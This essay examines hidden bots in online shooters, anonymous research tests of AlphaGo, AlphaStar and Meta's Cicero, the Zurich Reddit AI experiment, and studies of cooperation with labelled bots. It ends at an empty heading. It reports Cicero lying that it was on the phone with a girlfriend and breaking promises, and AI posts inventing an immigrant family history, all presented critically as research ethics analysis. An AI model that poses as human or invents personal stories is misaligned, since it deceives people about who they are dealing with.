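Robertson's *Marvel Rivals Players Are Furious Over "Deceitful" Attempts* reports that NetEase had neither acknowledged nor denied the bots about a year after release. By then it had made them harder to recognise. VideoGamer's *New Marvel Rivals update makes bots smarter than some players* describes how they began to spray pictures on walls, point out enemies and ask for healing in mid-2025. Players could still often spot a bot team because every hero wore the default costume. Pekmic's *Marvel Rivals has a bot problem, and Season 6 made it worse* reports that an update in January 2026 gave the bots varied costumes, which many players called deceitful. The first change has an innocent explanation, since a bot that points out enemies is a more useful teammate. The costumes seem to have no purpose except to make the bots look more like people.

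In August 2025, NetEase stated that Marvel Rivals "does not use EOMM", the matchmaking method designed to stop players from quitting, as PC Gamer's *Marvel Rivals reminds players it doesn't use 'EOMM'* reported. Players suspect something similar to EOMM, but the denial could be true and still not explain the bots. The *EOMM* paper is about choosing which people to pair, and a studio can also spare someone another defeat by giving them a team of bots to beat.

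In September 2026 NetEase increased the penalties for leaving Quick Match early. *Stricter Penalties for Inactivity, Throwing, and Leaving Matches Early* (2026) argues that "the time and effort every player invests deserves to be taken seriously", but does not mention bots. If leaving a bot match still counts as an offence, as ciaranxy found, a player who realises that the other team is all bots must either play on or take the penalty.

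### Shooters that label their bots

Park names five shooters that clearly label bots: Rainbow Six Siege, Halo Infinite, Battlefield 2042, Counter-Strike 2 and Call of Duty. He writes that these games use bots only for practice or to fill places until people arrive. He does not describe the labels, so it is unclear whether players see them above a character's head or have to check the scoreboard.

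These games show that a big commercial shooter can label its bots, but labelling posed less risk to them than it would to Fortnite. Their bots hold a place until a human player takes over, so they don't need to pass as human. In a 100-player survival match, nobody can take over a bot's place halfway through, and labels would reveal which opponents were easy targets. Players might hunt the bots for quick kills, or ignore them and save their ammunition for people.

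Labels could also drive players away by making bots easier to notice. GamesRadar+ reported that some Battlefield 6 players quit as soon as they saw bots.

### Testing the studios' case

Reducing waiting times is a weak reason to hide bots, since a label slows the queue only if people leave when they see it. Waiting times also don't explain the original pattern in Marvel Rivals very well. If NetEase had been short of players, bots should have appeared mostly at quiet hours and in similar numbers on both teams, but players reported facing teams of six bots after defeats. The later reports of bot matches after wins fit a shortage better, since the game had far fewer players by then.

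The studios have a stronger argument about beginners. PUBG Corp said many newer players were dying early without a kill, often without having hurt anyone. Losing does seem to drive some people away. PC Gamer reports that 5.1% of players in the *EOMM* study stopped playing after three straight losses, almost twice the rate after mixed results. But the rate was also higher after three straight wins than after mixed results, so constant easy wins might not keep people playing either.

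A studio could give beginners easy opponents and label them as bots. Marvel Rivals already has a mode against AI opponents with three difficulty levels. A label would remove the belief that one has beaten a person, so the studios' case for secrecy depends on how valuable that belief is. The increase in play after PUBG added unlabelled bots doesn't show how much it matters. Fortnite offers some evidence that bots can be fun without the belief. Park's friends assume that nearly everyone shooting at them is a bot, and they still play. One player, commenting on Epic's August 2026 post, asked for more collectable creatures in beginners' matches and wrote that bot lobbies "are not hurting anyone". But this evidence comes only from people who kept playing, and leaves out those who quit in disgust.

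### Testing the players' case

The players' best argument is that hidden bots mislead people about their own ability. Spilled.gg's *Data miners expose Fortnite bot-free mode actually contains dozens of AI opponents* (2025) reported that one newcomer to Fortnite was surprised to be winning matches, then "felt really stupid" after learning that most of the opponents had been bots. A Marvel Rivals player writes in Gideon's Gaming that tactics learned against bots were worthless against people, that bot matches distort a player's statistics, and that some acquaintances quit the game after finding out how much weaker they were without bots. These are only anecdotes, but they are hard to reconcile with Epic's promise to help players "grow in skill", since a person who wrongly believes they are beating humans has little reason to change how they play.

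The complaint that wins mean nothing is weaker, because all three games have ranked modes without bots for players who want their wins to count. Some people want human opponents without the pressure of a ranking, and Epic seemed to offer them that in July 2025 when it added an Expert option to Fortnite OG. Out of Games' *Fortnite's OG Mode Gets Optional Removal of Bots and Skill-based Matchmaking* quotes Epic's post, which described "old school matchmaking rules where anyone and everyone could be in your lobby". Players and journalists took this to mean a mode without bots, though the post did not promise one. Leakers then reported at least 60 bots and no more than ten humans in a match, but the bots were gone by July 31.

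Epic withdrew the Expert modes in August after they had apparently attracted few players, according to VideoGamer's *Fortnite removed two game modes with latest update*. This is some evidence against the idea that people are desperate to play only with people. The evidence is imperfect because the modes also dropped skill-based matching, so an average player who wanted human opponents had to accept much better ones.

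Players also often take humans for bots to explain why their team is losing, as PC Gamer's report on the bot matches points out. Park's friends ignore people shooting at them because they assume they are bots, and real players then kill them. Players can also become suspicious of the studio. When a Marvel Rivals producer called EOMM a myth, most of the players who responded did not believe him. PC Gamer thought it unlikely that the developers were lying and suggested that people are bad at judging chance. But a company can't easily reassure players about its matchmaking while refusing to discuss the bots they have already found.

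### Whether a general notice would be enough

A general notice would tell players that bots may appear in a match, without identifying them. The developers of Fortnite and PUBG have both given one. Epic published Fortnite's in two old blog posts, which the newcomer who felt stupid had evidently not seen. Beginners meet the most bots and are the least likely to have read seven-year-old news. Epic could reach them by putting the notice on the screen where players choose a mode.

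A notice that "bots may appear" would leave two problems even if everyone read it. It would apply equally to a match with one bot and a match with 92, though players would judge a victory in each very differently. It also wouldn't help players tell people from bots, and could make them suspect more people of being bots. PC Gamer's *'I kept trying to talk to them'* describes a Marvel Rivals player who spent a match trying to talk to a teammate with a friend's name and wondered why the friend was ignoring them. The teammate was a bot using the name of the friend, who had not been online for months. This happened in the mode against AI, where the player already knew that the match contained bots.

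A list of the bots after the match would deal with more of the players' complaints. Nobody could use it to pick out easy targets during play, the queue would be just as short, and players could see how many of their kills were against people. Studios could also leave bot matches out of the statistics. The list would come too late for the player talking to a bot with an absent friend's name, but NetEase could prevent that by not giving bots the names of people's friends.

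A player on a losing streak would also learn from the list that the win that cheered them up was against six bots. If it cheered them up only because they believed they had beaten people, no honest notice can preserve that effect. The general notice comes closest, because each player can assume the bots were in someone else's match.

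## Research agents that played people anonymously

Research laboratories have also put unlabelled bots among human players, in their case to measure how well the bots played. People who know an opponent is a machine may hunt for its blind spots or refuse to cooperate with it, and the result then depends on their reaction as well as on the machine's skill. Between 2016 and 2022, DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, tested two game-playing agents on people without telling them which opponent was the agent, and Meta tested one.

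### AlphaGo's "Master" account

DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one in March 2016, in a match the company had announced in advance. At the end of that year, accounts named Magister and Master began beating leading professionals in fast games on the Go servers Tygem and FoxGo. They won 60 games without a loss. Their opponents included Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, and Gu Li, who offered 100,000 yuan to anyone who could beat Master.

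DeepMind did not tell these opponents what they were playing, though many suspected a program because no known human won so consistently. On January 4, 2017, DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, announced that a new version of AlphaGo had been playing on the accounts. He said the company had wanted to check that the program worked as well as hoped, and he thanked the people who had played it. He didn't explain why the games had been anonymous.

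The secrecy probably added little to the result, since AlphaGo also beat Ke Jie 3–0 in an announced match in May 2017. Go has no conversation and no third player, so people who know they are playing a machine can't refuse to negotiate with it or team up against it. But the professionals had lost games in front of spectators to an opponent they had never agreed to help test.

### AlphaStar on the StarCraft II ladder

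In StarCraft II, players build armies and fight in real time without seeing the whole map. DeepMind (2019) estimated that a player has about 10^26 legal actions at every step, so opponents can use unusual strategies that an AI has never encountered. Its agent AlphaStar beat two professionals in laboratory matches in December 2018. Critics objected that AlphaStar had superhuman speed and precision, according to Scientific American, so DeepMind slowed it down before testing it on the game's public European ladder, where players compete for a ranking.

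This time players heard about the test beforehand. In July 2019 Blizzard, the game's publisher, added a pop-up that let players opt in or out of possible matches against AlphaStar at any time. Blizzard's *DeepMind Research on Ladder* explained that AlphaStar would play anonymously because DeepMind wanted it to face people's "usual mix of strategies". Blizzard would not reveal when or how often AlphaStar played. A loss to it would lower a player's rating like any other loss.

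The final version of AlphaStar played 90 games, 30 with each of StarCraft's three races, and reached Grandmaster, the top league, with all three. Its rating was higher than those of 99.8% of ranked players, most of whom it never played. *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) incorrectly states that it defeated 99.8% of active players. The forum thread *AlphaStar reaches GM in all three races* (2019) quotes a caution from DeepMind's paper that the data for each race were limited.

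Asking players for permission probably made DeepMind's test only slightly less realistic. Volunteers knew that any opponent might be AlphaStar, but it played so few games that they had little reason to suspect a particular opponent. The volunteers may have differed from other players, perhaps by being more curious about AI, but that seems a minor problem for measuring how well a program plays.

Disclosure was weaker after the matches. Blizzard promised that DeepMind would release replays with its paper, but did not promise to notify each person who had played AlphaStar. A volunteer who never looked through the replays might not know they had faced it.

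### Cicero in an online Diplomacy league

Meta's agent Cicero played Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players fight over a map of Europe, with people who thought it was human. Before each turn, players negotiate privately in pairs, and then all move at once. An attack usually needs another player's support, so a player whom nobody trusts will struggle. Cicero therefore had to win people over in conversation.

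Cicero combined a planner with a language model. The planner predicted what each player would do, given the board and the conversation so far. It then chose a move for Cicero and a useful move for the person it was talking to. The language model, trained on 12.9 million messages from human games, wrote a message to fit those two moves. Filters removed messages that made no sense, contradicted the plan or revealed too much. Cicero revised its plan whenever it sent or received a message, so it could promise one move and make another a few minutes later.

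Meta entered Cicero in 40 games on webDiplomacy.net between August 19 and October 13, 2022. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022) report in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* that it sent 5,277 messages and faced 82 people. With six opponents in every game, each person faced it about three times on average. Negotiations lasted five minutes a turn. Cicero's average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its opponents. It finished in the top 10% of players who played more than one game and won an eight-game tournament within the league.

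The league's organisers knew more than its players. In a Reddit exchange with edwardzachary785 and Specialist-Regret241, the Cicero team, posting as MetaAI_Official, said that members of the Diplomacy community had designed the league. The team credited "Markus", presumably the paper's co-author Markus Zijlstra, with getting people to play lots of games.

webDiplomacy did tell its users that it took part in AI research and that some game modes included AI agents. For these players, that notice may have been worse than none. webDiplomacy had openly announced its bots, but for one-on-one games and for "gunboat" games, in which players cannot talk. Someone who had read the announcement carefully had good reason to think that a seven-player game with conversation contained only people.

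After the experiment, Meta told all the players that they had faced an AI, asked for their consent to publish their conversations, and offered them ways to contact the researchers. The consent seems to have covered publishing the conversations but not using the results, because the paper's supplement gives every participant's average score. Meta (2022) announced Cicero on November 22.

In that supplement, Brown, Dinan and colleagues (2022) give two reasons for the secrecy. They wanted to see whether Cicero could pass as a human, and they expected players who knew about it to favour it or turn against it. They had some evidence for the second reason from their earlier experiments with the version without conversation, in which several players said they had tried to identify the agent so that they could attack it. Researchers can learn very little about how well an agent negotiates if the other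 six players have decided to attack it.

*On the Diplomacy AI* argues that hiding that Cicero was an AI also gave it an advantage. A person you betray may spend the rest of the game taking revenge, which is a good reason not to betray them. Cicero instead looked for its best next move. If players had known this, they could have betrayed it with less to fear.

So the score measures how well Cicero plays when its opponents assume it can hold a grudge. It supports Meta's claim of human-level play in an anonymous league. It's weaker evidence that Meta can achieve its larger ambition of building agents that negotiate and work with people, since those people would often know they were dealing with an AI.

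*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) found that Cicero beat the average human in a later set of games, but that players thought humans communicated more transparently and cooperated better on strategy.

### The phone call with a girlfriend

During one game, Cicero went offline for ten minutes because of a technical failure. When it returned, a player asked where it had been, and it answered, "I am on the phone with my [girlfriend]". Emily Dinan, a lead author of the Cicero paper, made the exchange public. Park and colleagues call the message a bald-faced lie and suggest that it may have helped Cicero by making the player trust it more.

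The excuse about a phone call with a girlfriend probably wasn't a tactic, though it may have worked as one. Cicero's planner dealt only with moves on the board. The language model had learned from people who chat about their lives during games, so it produced the kind of excuse they give. Brown and colleagues already knew that it invented personal details. They had blocked about 100 words and phrases, such as "timezone" and "internet", to make this less common, but the block didn't stop it from mentioning a girlfriend.

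In Diplomacy, agreements are not binding and players can misrepresent their plans, as Meta's introduction to the game explains. In one game Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to move against England and then promised to defend England. The team said on Reddit, as MetaAI_Official, that Cicero only "lied" by accident, when its plans changed. That is hard to reconcile with this game, because Cicero agreed to the attack before it promised to defend England. But even a deliberate false promise would have been part of the game that England's player had chosen to play. The player could judge the promise against the position on the board and would see Cicero break it when the moves were revealed.

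Cicero's made-up phone call with a girlfriend had nothing to do with the position on the board, and no later move could expose it. A human player might have told the same petty lie about what he was doing, but Cicero's message also gave false evidence that it was human. People who join a game in which players break alliances haven't thereby agreed to be misled about whether the other players are human.

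Meta could have kept the test blind without this lie by having Cicero say "Sorry, I lost my connection," which would have been roughly true. A direct question such as "are you a bot?" is harder to handle, because refusing to answer is almost an admission. Gausen and colleagues would require a truthful answer, which would end the blind test for that game. Researchers could then leave the game out of their results. Meta would probably have lost very few games this way, since no message during the 40 games suggested that a player thought Cicero was an AI. One player mentioned a suspicion in the chat after a game.

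### AI comments on Reddit

Researchers connected with the University of Zurich ran a hidden test outside a game and got a much angrier response. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), they posted AI-written replies without readers' consent on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it.

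The forum's rules required people to disclose AI-generated posts. The Week's *Secret AI experiment on Reddit accused of ethical violations* reports that the researchers didn't tell the moderators about the study until March 2025, and defended breaking the rules by citing the study's importance to society. The moderators complained to the university and asked it to block the study's publication. Reddit's top lawyer announced plans for formal legal demands. The university stood by its approval of the study but gave the lead researcher a warning. The researchers later decided not to publish their results.

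Some of the replies contained invented life stories. The software developer Simon Willison quotes one about the immigration history of a woman's family, including a father who received amnesty in 1993. Cicero's invented girlfriend had no bearing on the negotiation, but this invented family was part of the argument. Readers had reason to give it weight, because personal experience of immigration is relevant to a debate about it.

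Willison compares this with Meta's bots on Facebook, one of which claimed to have a child in a New York school programme. Those posts carried a Meta AI label, so readers at least had a reason to doubt the claim.

The Zurich researchers defended the secrecy much as the game laboratories did. They argued that people who have agreed to take part behave differently from people who don't know that someone is trying to persuade them. That is probably right, but Meta could say the same about Cicero, so the need for realism doesn't explain why the Reddit experiment caused so much more anger.

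Differences in stakes and permission explain it better. A Diplomacy player who trusted Cicero might lose a two-hour game, whereas a forum member might change a political opinion because of an invented family. webDiplomacy had also cooperated with Meta, supplying the training data and removing personal information from live messages before Cicero received them. The Zurich team had no such arrangement with the forum and broke its rules.

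### Whether opting in and learning the truth later are enough

Trott writes in *Informed consent is central to research ethics* that researchers can usually deceive participants only if the study poses no physical or psychological risk, has high research value and includes a debriefing immediately after participation. Trott distinguishes deception from incomplete disclosure, in which researchers don't explain everything they are testing.

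For studies that deceive participants, the American Psychological Association's ethics code also requires that no honest method would work and that participants can withdraw their data once they learn the truth. US federal rules make it easier to approve brief, harmless experiments on adults who agree beforehand that researchers may mislead them. Those rules mainly cover federally funded research, so a company testing a game agent with its own money has more freedom to set its own standards.

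AlphaStar's test nearly meets all of these conditions. The volunteers knew that they might face an AI and that nobody would tell them when, so not identifying it in a particular match was incomplete disclosure, not deception. A message to each opponent after the trial would have fixed the test's main defect.

Cicero's players had not agreed to meet a hidden AI, so Meta has to justify the deception by the low risk, the value of the research and the debriefing. Someone who played Cicero in August may have waited until October or later to learn that it was an AI. Meta could hardly have told people after each game, because the same players kept coming back and would have warned the others. Under the psychologists' code, researchers may delay debriefing until they have finished collecting data.

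It's harder to show that Meta had no honest alternative. Meta could have asked people joining the league to accept that some games might include an AI, and Markus was well placed to ask them. The researchers' worry that players would hunt the agent is a serious objection, more so than in StarCraft, because six suspicious Diplomacy players can together destroy one opponent, while a suspicious StarCraft player can change only their own play.

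A league could make hunting for the agent less rewarding by putting it in only some of the games. If the agent joined one game in ten, a player who attacked a random opponent as a suspected bot would be right only once in 60 tries. But Meta would need 400 games to get 40 with Cicero, which is a lot for a small league. If the agent joined one game in three, Meta would need 120 games, and a random guess would be right once in 18 tries. Players might guess better than that, although those in the earlier experiments often couldn't tell which player was the agent. This design would have been slower and somewhat less realistic than Meta's, but it looks feasible.

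If an agent can talk, a volunteer's consent to playing with an unidentified AI also doesn't settle what the AI may claim about itself. A volunteer might be happy to negotiate with it but object to it inventing a girlfriend or a family history of immigration. Researchers could mention this possibility when they ask for consent, but it would be better to limit the agent to statements about the game and a few true explanations for delays.

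Some public tests don't need a hidden agent. Krafton tested its PUBG teammate Ella openly as an AI. Players of the finished game would also know Ella was an AI, so Krafton needed to see how people played with a teammate they recognised as one. Researchers can also avoid deceiving people by simulating them. *Superhuman Game AI Disclosure* (2025) uses artificial players, from casual to expert, to study reactions to learning that an opponent is a superhuman AI. Artificial players don't need to give consent, but their frustration is only a prediction of how people would feel.

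## Experiments on cooperation when players are told about bots

Meta hid Cicero's identity partly because it expected players to turn against an agent they knew was an AI. Researchers have tested that expectation in simple games played for money, where they can keep a bot's behaviour the same and change only its label. People usually cooperate less with a partner labelled as a bot, but the size of the drop varies a lot between experiments. In some recent experiments with language models, cooperation stayed the same or rose. Labelling a bot, or leaving it unlabelled, can also change how people treat the other humans in the game.

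### The prisoner's dilemma

Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019), in *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*, had people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect in each round. The table shows typical textbook payoffs in points. Mutual cooperation was also worth 3 points in this experiment.

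| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **You cooperate** | 3 each | 0 for you, 5 for your partner |
| **You defect** | 5 for you, 0 for your partner | 1 each |

A player earns more in any single round by defecting, whether the partner cooperates (5 points instead of 3) or defects (1 instead of 0). But two players who defect in all 50 rounds earn only 50 points each, while two who always cooperate earn 150 each. Repeated play makes cooperation easier to sustain because each player can later punish a partner who defects.

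The researchers recruited 698 people online. About half played against another person and half against S++, a learning algorithm that rewards cooperation, forgives occasional lapses and punishes prolonged defection. The researchers told some people in each half the truth about their partner and lied to the others. Among those playing a human, 170 knew it and 180 believed their partner was a bot. Among those playing the bot, 188 knew it and 160 believed their partner was human. This design separates the effect of how a partner plays from the effect of what people think the partner is.

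Across both labels, people cooperated 46% of the time with bots and 41% with humans. Believing that their partner was a bot lowered cooperation by about ten percentage points. Bots that passed as human therefore got more cooperation than real humans did, while bots recognised as bots got less.

The label made no significant difference in the first round, but from the second round through all 50, people cooperated less with partners labelled as bots, regardless of how those partners had played so far. Correctly labelled bots eventually got as much cooperation as humans known to be human, but only because cooperation between humans had declined by then. The researchers also told another 190 people that they would do better to treat the bot like a human. The advice made no difference, although it was probably good, since people who cooperated more with bots tended to earn more.

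The algorithm may have helped sustain the gap. S++ has an "aspiration level", its expected payoff, and the lower this falls, the less likely S++ is to pursue mutual cooperation. It fell further when people knew they were playing a bot, because they defected more. The label could therefore have led people to defect, making the bot less cooperative and giving them a reason to keep defecting.

### Partners that run on language models

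In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,152 students in China to play a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. Players had a new partner in each round, and partners exchanged messages before choosing whether to cooperate. The AI partners ran on GPT-4 and had a cooperative, selfish or fair persona. The fair persona balanced self-interest with the common interest, giving slightly more weight to self-interest.

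When the labels were visible, students cooperated with the fair agents, which occasionally broke a promise, about as much as with humans. They cooperated somewhat less with the cooperative agents, even though these kept their promises, and much less with the selfish ones. Wang and colleagues suggest that people respond well to a partner that is willing to cooperate but does not do so unconditionally.

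Students still broke promises to the fair agents more often than to humans, so the label had some effect. The results are also consistent with a drop in cooperation of up to about a third of a standard deviation, which is too small to detect reliably with 144 students in each condition.

Labelled bots did better still in an experiment where they competed with people for partners. In *Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners*, Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) gave a "selector" 10 points in each round and a choice of two candidates. The selector could ask them both a question, read their answers, and keep the points or give them to one candidate. Points given away tripled to 30, and the chosen candidate decided how many to send back. A mixed group had five selectors, five human candidates and five bots running on GPT-4o. The paper's three experiments had 975 participants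 in total.

In the first experiment, bots sent back 19.1 points on average and humans 11.4. The bots' messages were also about two and a half times as long as the humans', so an attentive selector could have recognised them. Yet without labels, selectors chose humans 45% of the time and bots 41%. Always picking the candidate with the longer reply would have led them to the most profitable one about three times in four.

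In the second experiment, the researchers told everyone that some candidates might be bots, and in half of the groups they used icons to mark each candidate as a bot or a human. The icons initially made selectors less likely to choose bots. In the first two rounds, selectors chose bots 36% of the time and humans 53%. By the second half of the game, they chose bots 54% of the time and humans 39%.

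Selectors probably overcame their bias because they could compare labelled bots with labelled humans side by side and learn what each candidate would have sent back. In the 2019 experiment, each person had only one partner, so they couldn't make that comparison. Jiang's bots were also far more generous than the humans. If the bots had been stingier, selectors would presumably have learned from the icons to avoid them, which would be bad for whoever runs the bots but good for the players.

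A Chinese experiment had a similar result. Tan, Li and Wu (2025), in *Who is More Trustworthy, AI or Humans?*, found that adults trusted AI and human partners about equally at the start of a repeated trust game, then invested more in the AI. They were also more willing to invest again after the AI let them down than after a human did.

The lasting ten-point drop in cooperation reported in 2019 is a poor predictor of how players will treat a labelled language-model character that they meet often and that treats them well. It may still describe how players react in a short first encounter, before they have learned anything about the bot.

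### Mistrust and exploitation

People might cooperate less with a labelled bot because they doubt it will cooperate, or because they expect it to and see no harm in exploiting it. A bot can overcome this doubt by cooperating, but that also makes it easier to exploit.

In a 2021 study by Karpus and colleagues, people were more likely to exploit AI agents than humans and felt less guilty about it, according to the review *Generative Agent-Based Models for Complex Systems Research* (2024). In the early rounds with icons in Jiang's experiment, selectors avoided the labelled bots even though they expected them to return at least as much as the humans, so doubt doesn't seem to explain their choices either.

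*Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions* (Harrell and Traeger, 2025) reports two experiments with 4,171 American adults. Everyone first played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against a simple program, which half of them believed was a person. People cooperated less when they knew it was a bot. If the program cooperated in every round, the gap between the two groups grew as the game went on, which shows exploitation developing over time. The programs never changed their strategy, so the feedback loop that may have affected S++ can't explain the growing gap.

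When the program always defected, the pattern reversed, and people ended up cooperating more with the known bot than with the supposed human. They may have been trying to get it to cooperate, or they may have taken its behaviour less personally.

People's concern for a bot's payoff also depends on who gets its winnings. *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines* reports an experiment that varied the recipient. People mostly stopped caring about the machine's payoff when nobody or the machine itself received the money, but many still cared when it went to a human behind the machine. A tag that just reads "bot" may therefore suggest that cheating the character hurts nobody. If the character is an AI agent trading for an absent player, a tag that names the player would correct that impression.

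Telling players which person a bot is playing for probably wouldn't fully restore cooperation. In *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2024), ChatGPT made decisions for real participants, who kept the proceeds. Their partners were still less fair, trusting and cooperative when they knew that ChatGPT was deciding. Expected payoffs fell by an average of 6% across five games, ranging from 3% in the prisoner's dilemma to 10% in a game about dividing a sum of money.

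### One labelled bot in a group

All of these experiments let people respond to a particular partner, but in many games cooperation involves a whole group, as when players pool materials in a guild bank. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation*, Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026) studied groups of three people and one bot. They told some groups that the fourth player was an AI and others that it was a human. In each of ten rounds, players received 100 tokens and chose how many to put into a shared pot. The pot grew by half, and all four players split it equally. A player got back only 0.375 of each token they put in, but if all four put in everything, each ended up with 150.

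The label made almost no difference to the contributions of the 236 participants. The averages for the two sets of groups differed by 0.4 tokens, and the researchers could rule out a gap of more than five. The label also had no detectable effect on how participants played a single prisoner's dilemma afterwards, supposedly with another member of their group.

This is good evidence that labeling a bot need not reduce cooperation in a group, but participants had few ways to react to the label. They saw only the group's total contribution. Some bots contributed all 100 tokens every round and others contributed nothing, and even this difference had no significant effect on how much the humans gave. Players also could not withhold tokens from the bot without withholding them from the two other humans. The result therefore applies better to a guild bank than to a trade with one character. Nearly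 a fifth of participants doubted what the researchers had told them about the group, although excluding them did not change the conclusion.

In *Stingy bots can improve human welfare in experimental sharing networks*, people shared wealth with their neighbours in a network. A separate test with 128 people compared hidden bots with bots labelled "bot" on the screen. When the bots returned favours, average wealth was 228 units with hidden bots and 248 with labelled ones, which was not a statistically significant difference. The test was too small to show whether labels helped or hurt. By its reported margins of error, labels could have reduced wealth by about 10% or raised it by more than 25%.

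The proportion of bots may matter more than whether there are any. Mutzner and colleagues contrast their result with a 2025 experiment by Makovi and colleagues, whose participants believed that all their partners were machines and cooperated less as a result. Letting people punish each other narrowed the gap, but only punishments and rewards together closed it. One labelled bot in a party of four may therefore change little, while a Fortnite lobby with dozens of labelled bots might feel very different to human players.

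An earlier 2023 study by Makovi's group examined trust in mixed societies of people and bots. Dolan (2023) reports in *Groundbreaking psychology research sheds light on the trust dynamics of human-machine collectives* that people treated the machines differently from humans, and that this affected how trust formed in the group. According to the study's title, trust depends on "the perceived consensus about cooperative norms". If that holds in games, a community that agrees on how to treat its bots may get on better with them than one whose members each have to guess.

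### How bots change trust between humans

The best evidence that labels have a downside comes from the second half of Harrell and Traeger's experiments. After playing the program, everyone played ten rounds with a new partner, who was a real person. People who had just played a labelled bot cooperated less with this person than people who had played the same program under a human label. For somebody who would otherwise have cooperated half the time, the effects would lower that rate to about 32% in the first experiment and 43% in the second.

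People who had met a bot may have cooperated less because they suspected the next partner was a bot too. In the first experiment, they rated the new partner as slightly less likely to be a real person, by 0.3 points on a seven-point scale. Harrell and Traeger changed how they paired people in the second experiment, and the difference in suspicion disappeared, but people who had played a labelled bot still cooperated less. Reduced empathy seems to explain part of this. People felt less empathy for a partner when they learned it was a bot, and those who felt less empathy also cooperated less with the next human.

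The bot's behaviour also affected how people treated the next human they played. People cooperated more if their bot had copied their last move (a strategy called tit for tat) than if it had moved at random. In both experiments this benefit was initially larger than the harm from the label, so a labelled bot that played tit for tat left people more cooperative than a disguised bot that moved at random. In the second experiment, the benefit wore off after about five rounds. A studio worried that labels will make its players less cooperative could start by programming its bots to cooperate with players who cooperate.

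Hidden bots can also distort what people learn about each other. In Jiang's unlabelled groups, selectors attributed some of the bots' generosity to humans and some of the humans' greed to bots. They overestimated what humans would return by 1.4 points and underestimated what bots would return by 5.4. This gave the human candidates a better reputation than they deserved. Hidden bots that behaved badly would presumably make humans look worse. For example, if an unlabelled bot keeps grabbing the treasure and leaving, newcomers may conclude that the people in the game are rude.

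The humans in Jiang's groups lost that unearned advantage when bots were labelled. When selectors began to favour the labelled bots, human candidates didn't compete by offering more. In the second experiment they returned less, which protected their earnings for a while. In the third experiment, which ran for 18 rounds instead of ten, they earned less in the later rounds.

### Suspicion when bots are unmarked

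Players who know that some characters are bots, but not which ones, may still treat others about as well as they treat known humans. Dvorak and colleagues tested a version of this situation. In some treatments, participants could secretly let ChatGPT decide for them, and their partners knew that this was possible. Participants handed over 42% of their decisions, and people expected others to do so. Those who didn't know whether they faced a person or ChatGPT scored 0.71 on the researchers' index of fair and cooperative choices, compared with 0.69 for people facing a known human and 0.65 for those facing a known AI.

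The students in Wang's study also showed much the same pattern of cooperation when the researchers told them only that their partners were "intelligent machines or humans". Knowing that a partner might be a bot doesn't seem to make people treat every partner as a bot.

Suspicion may take time to build, however. In Jiang's 18-round experiment, selectors without labels increasingly kept their points rather than investing in anyone, and those with the least accurate beliefs about the candidates were the most likely to do so. Selectors with labels moved their investments to the bots instead. Selectors without labels still invested in somebody in roughly nine of every ten later rounds, but 18 rounds is a short time compared with a year in an online world.

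If suspicion does spread, it can reduce cooperation between humans. The 180 people in the 2019 experiment who wrongly believed that their human partner was a bot also cooperated less.

Suppose one character in ten is a bot, and believing that a partner is a bot reduces cooperation by ten percentage points. Labelling every bot would then lower average cooperation by one point. Without labels, the drop depends on how many characters players believe are bots. If they suspect one in five, average cooperation falls by two points, and some of the characters they cooperate less with are human. Hiding the bots therefore preserves more cooperation than labelling them only if players suspect fewer characters than there are bots. Suspicion probably affects players less than an explicit label does, so the true comparison is likely to favour hiding bots somewhat more than this calculation suggests.

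*Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (2026) found that people would pay to punish others for using language models. They punished those who only reported low use more harshly than those whose low use they could see. Players suspected of being bots may likewise be disbelieved when they deny it. A label from the platform would help more, provided players trust the platform to label every bot.

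### From money games to lasting communities

Makovi told the news site PsyPost that her 2023 study captured a "stylized society" and that whether people act differently with bots outside the laboratory "remains to be seen". The experiments are a reasonable guide to some parts of online games, where conditions are similar to those in the laboratory. In a quick match, for example, a player meets anonymous teammates, needs their help for a short while and may never see them again.

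These experiments are less relevant to bots that play as opponents. Two players trying to shoot each other have little cooperation to lose, so the trade-off between transparency and cooperation gives a studio almost no reason to hide enemy bots. The trade-off matters more for bots that act as teammates, trading partners or possible allies, as in Diplomacy.

Guilds and other lasting communities differ from the experiments in ways that could shrink or enlarge the effects. Members remember one another, talk between games and can expel people who behave badly. Jiang and colleagues deliberately left out individual reputations, so a human candidate could not win selectors back by becoming known as generous, whereas a reliable human in a guild could. A labelled bot could also earn a reputation, and members might then judge it by its record instead of its label. But Harrell and Traeger found that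 only ten rounds with a labelled bot affected how people treated the next human. These experiments don't show whether the effect would grow over months of such meetings or whether people would learn not to let their experience with bots affect how they treat humans.

The experiments also provide little evidence about whether players would quit. Participants took part for money and usually had to finish to earn all of it, whereas people join a guild largely for the company and can leave whenever they like. Losing a third of its members over bots would be a bigger problem for a guild than a drop of ten percentage points in cooperation.

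These experiments also don't show how players treat their companions after finding out that one of them was a bot, because deceived participants typically learned the truth only after the games ended, if at all. In a virtual world that people use for years, somebody is likely to find out, so the advantage that hidden bots had in these experiments may be temporary.

Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues think people might accept being deceived if they value the better cooperation enough. They point out that a bot can't ask someone for permission to pass as human, because the question would give it away. People would have to agree on a policy in advance. Strangers in a queue can do this only through an opt-in like AlphaStar's, but a guild or a private server could vote. The ethicist Brent Mittelstadt, commenting on the study for Nature Middle East (2019), preferred a right to know as the default in most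 situations, or at least wherever the interaction could cause material or psychological harm. A guild that voted for hidden bots would also need to tell new members about the policy before they joined, since they had no say in the vote.

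## Experiments on whether players can spot a bot and how the belief changes play

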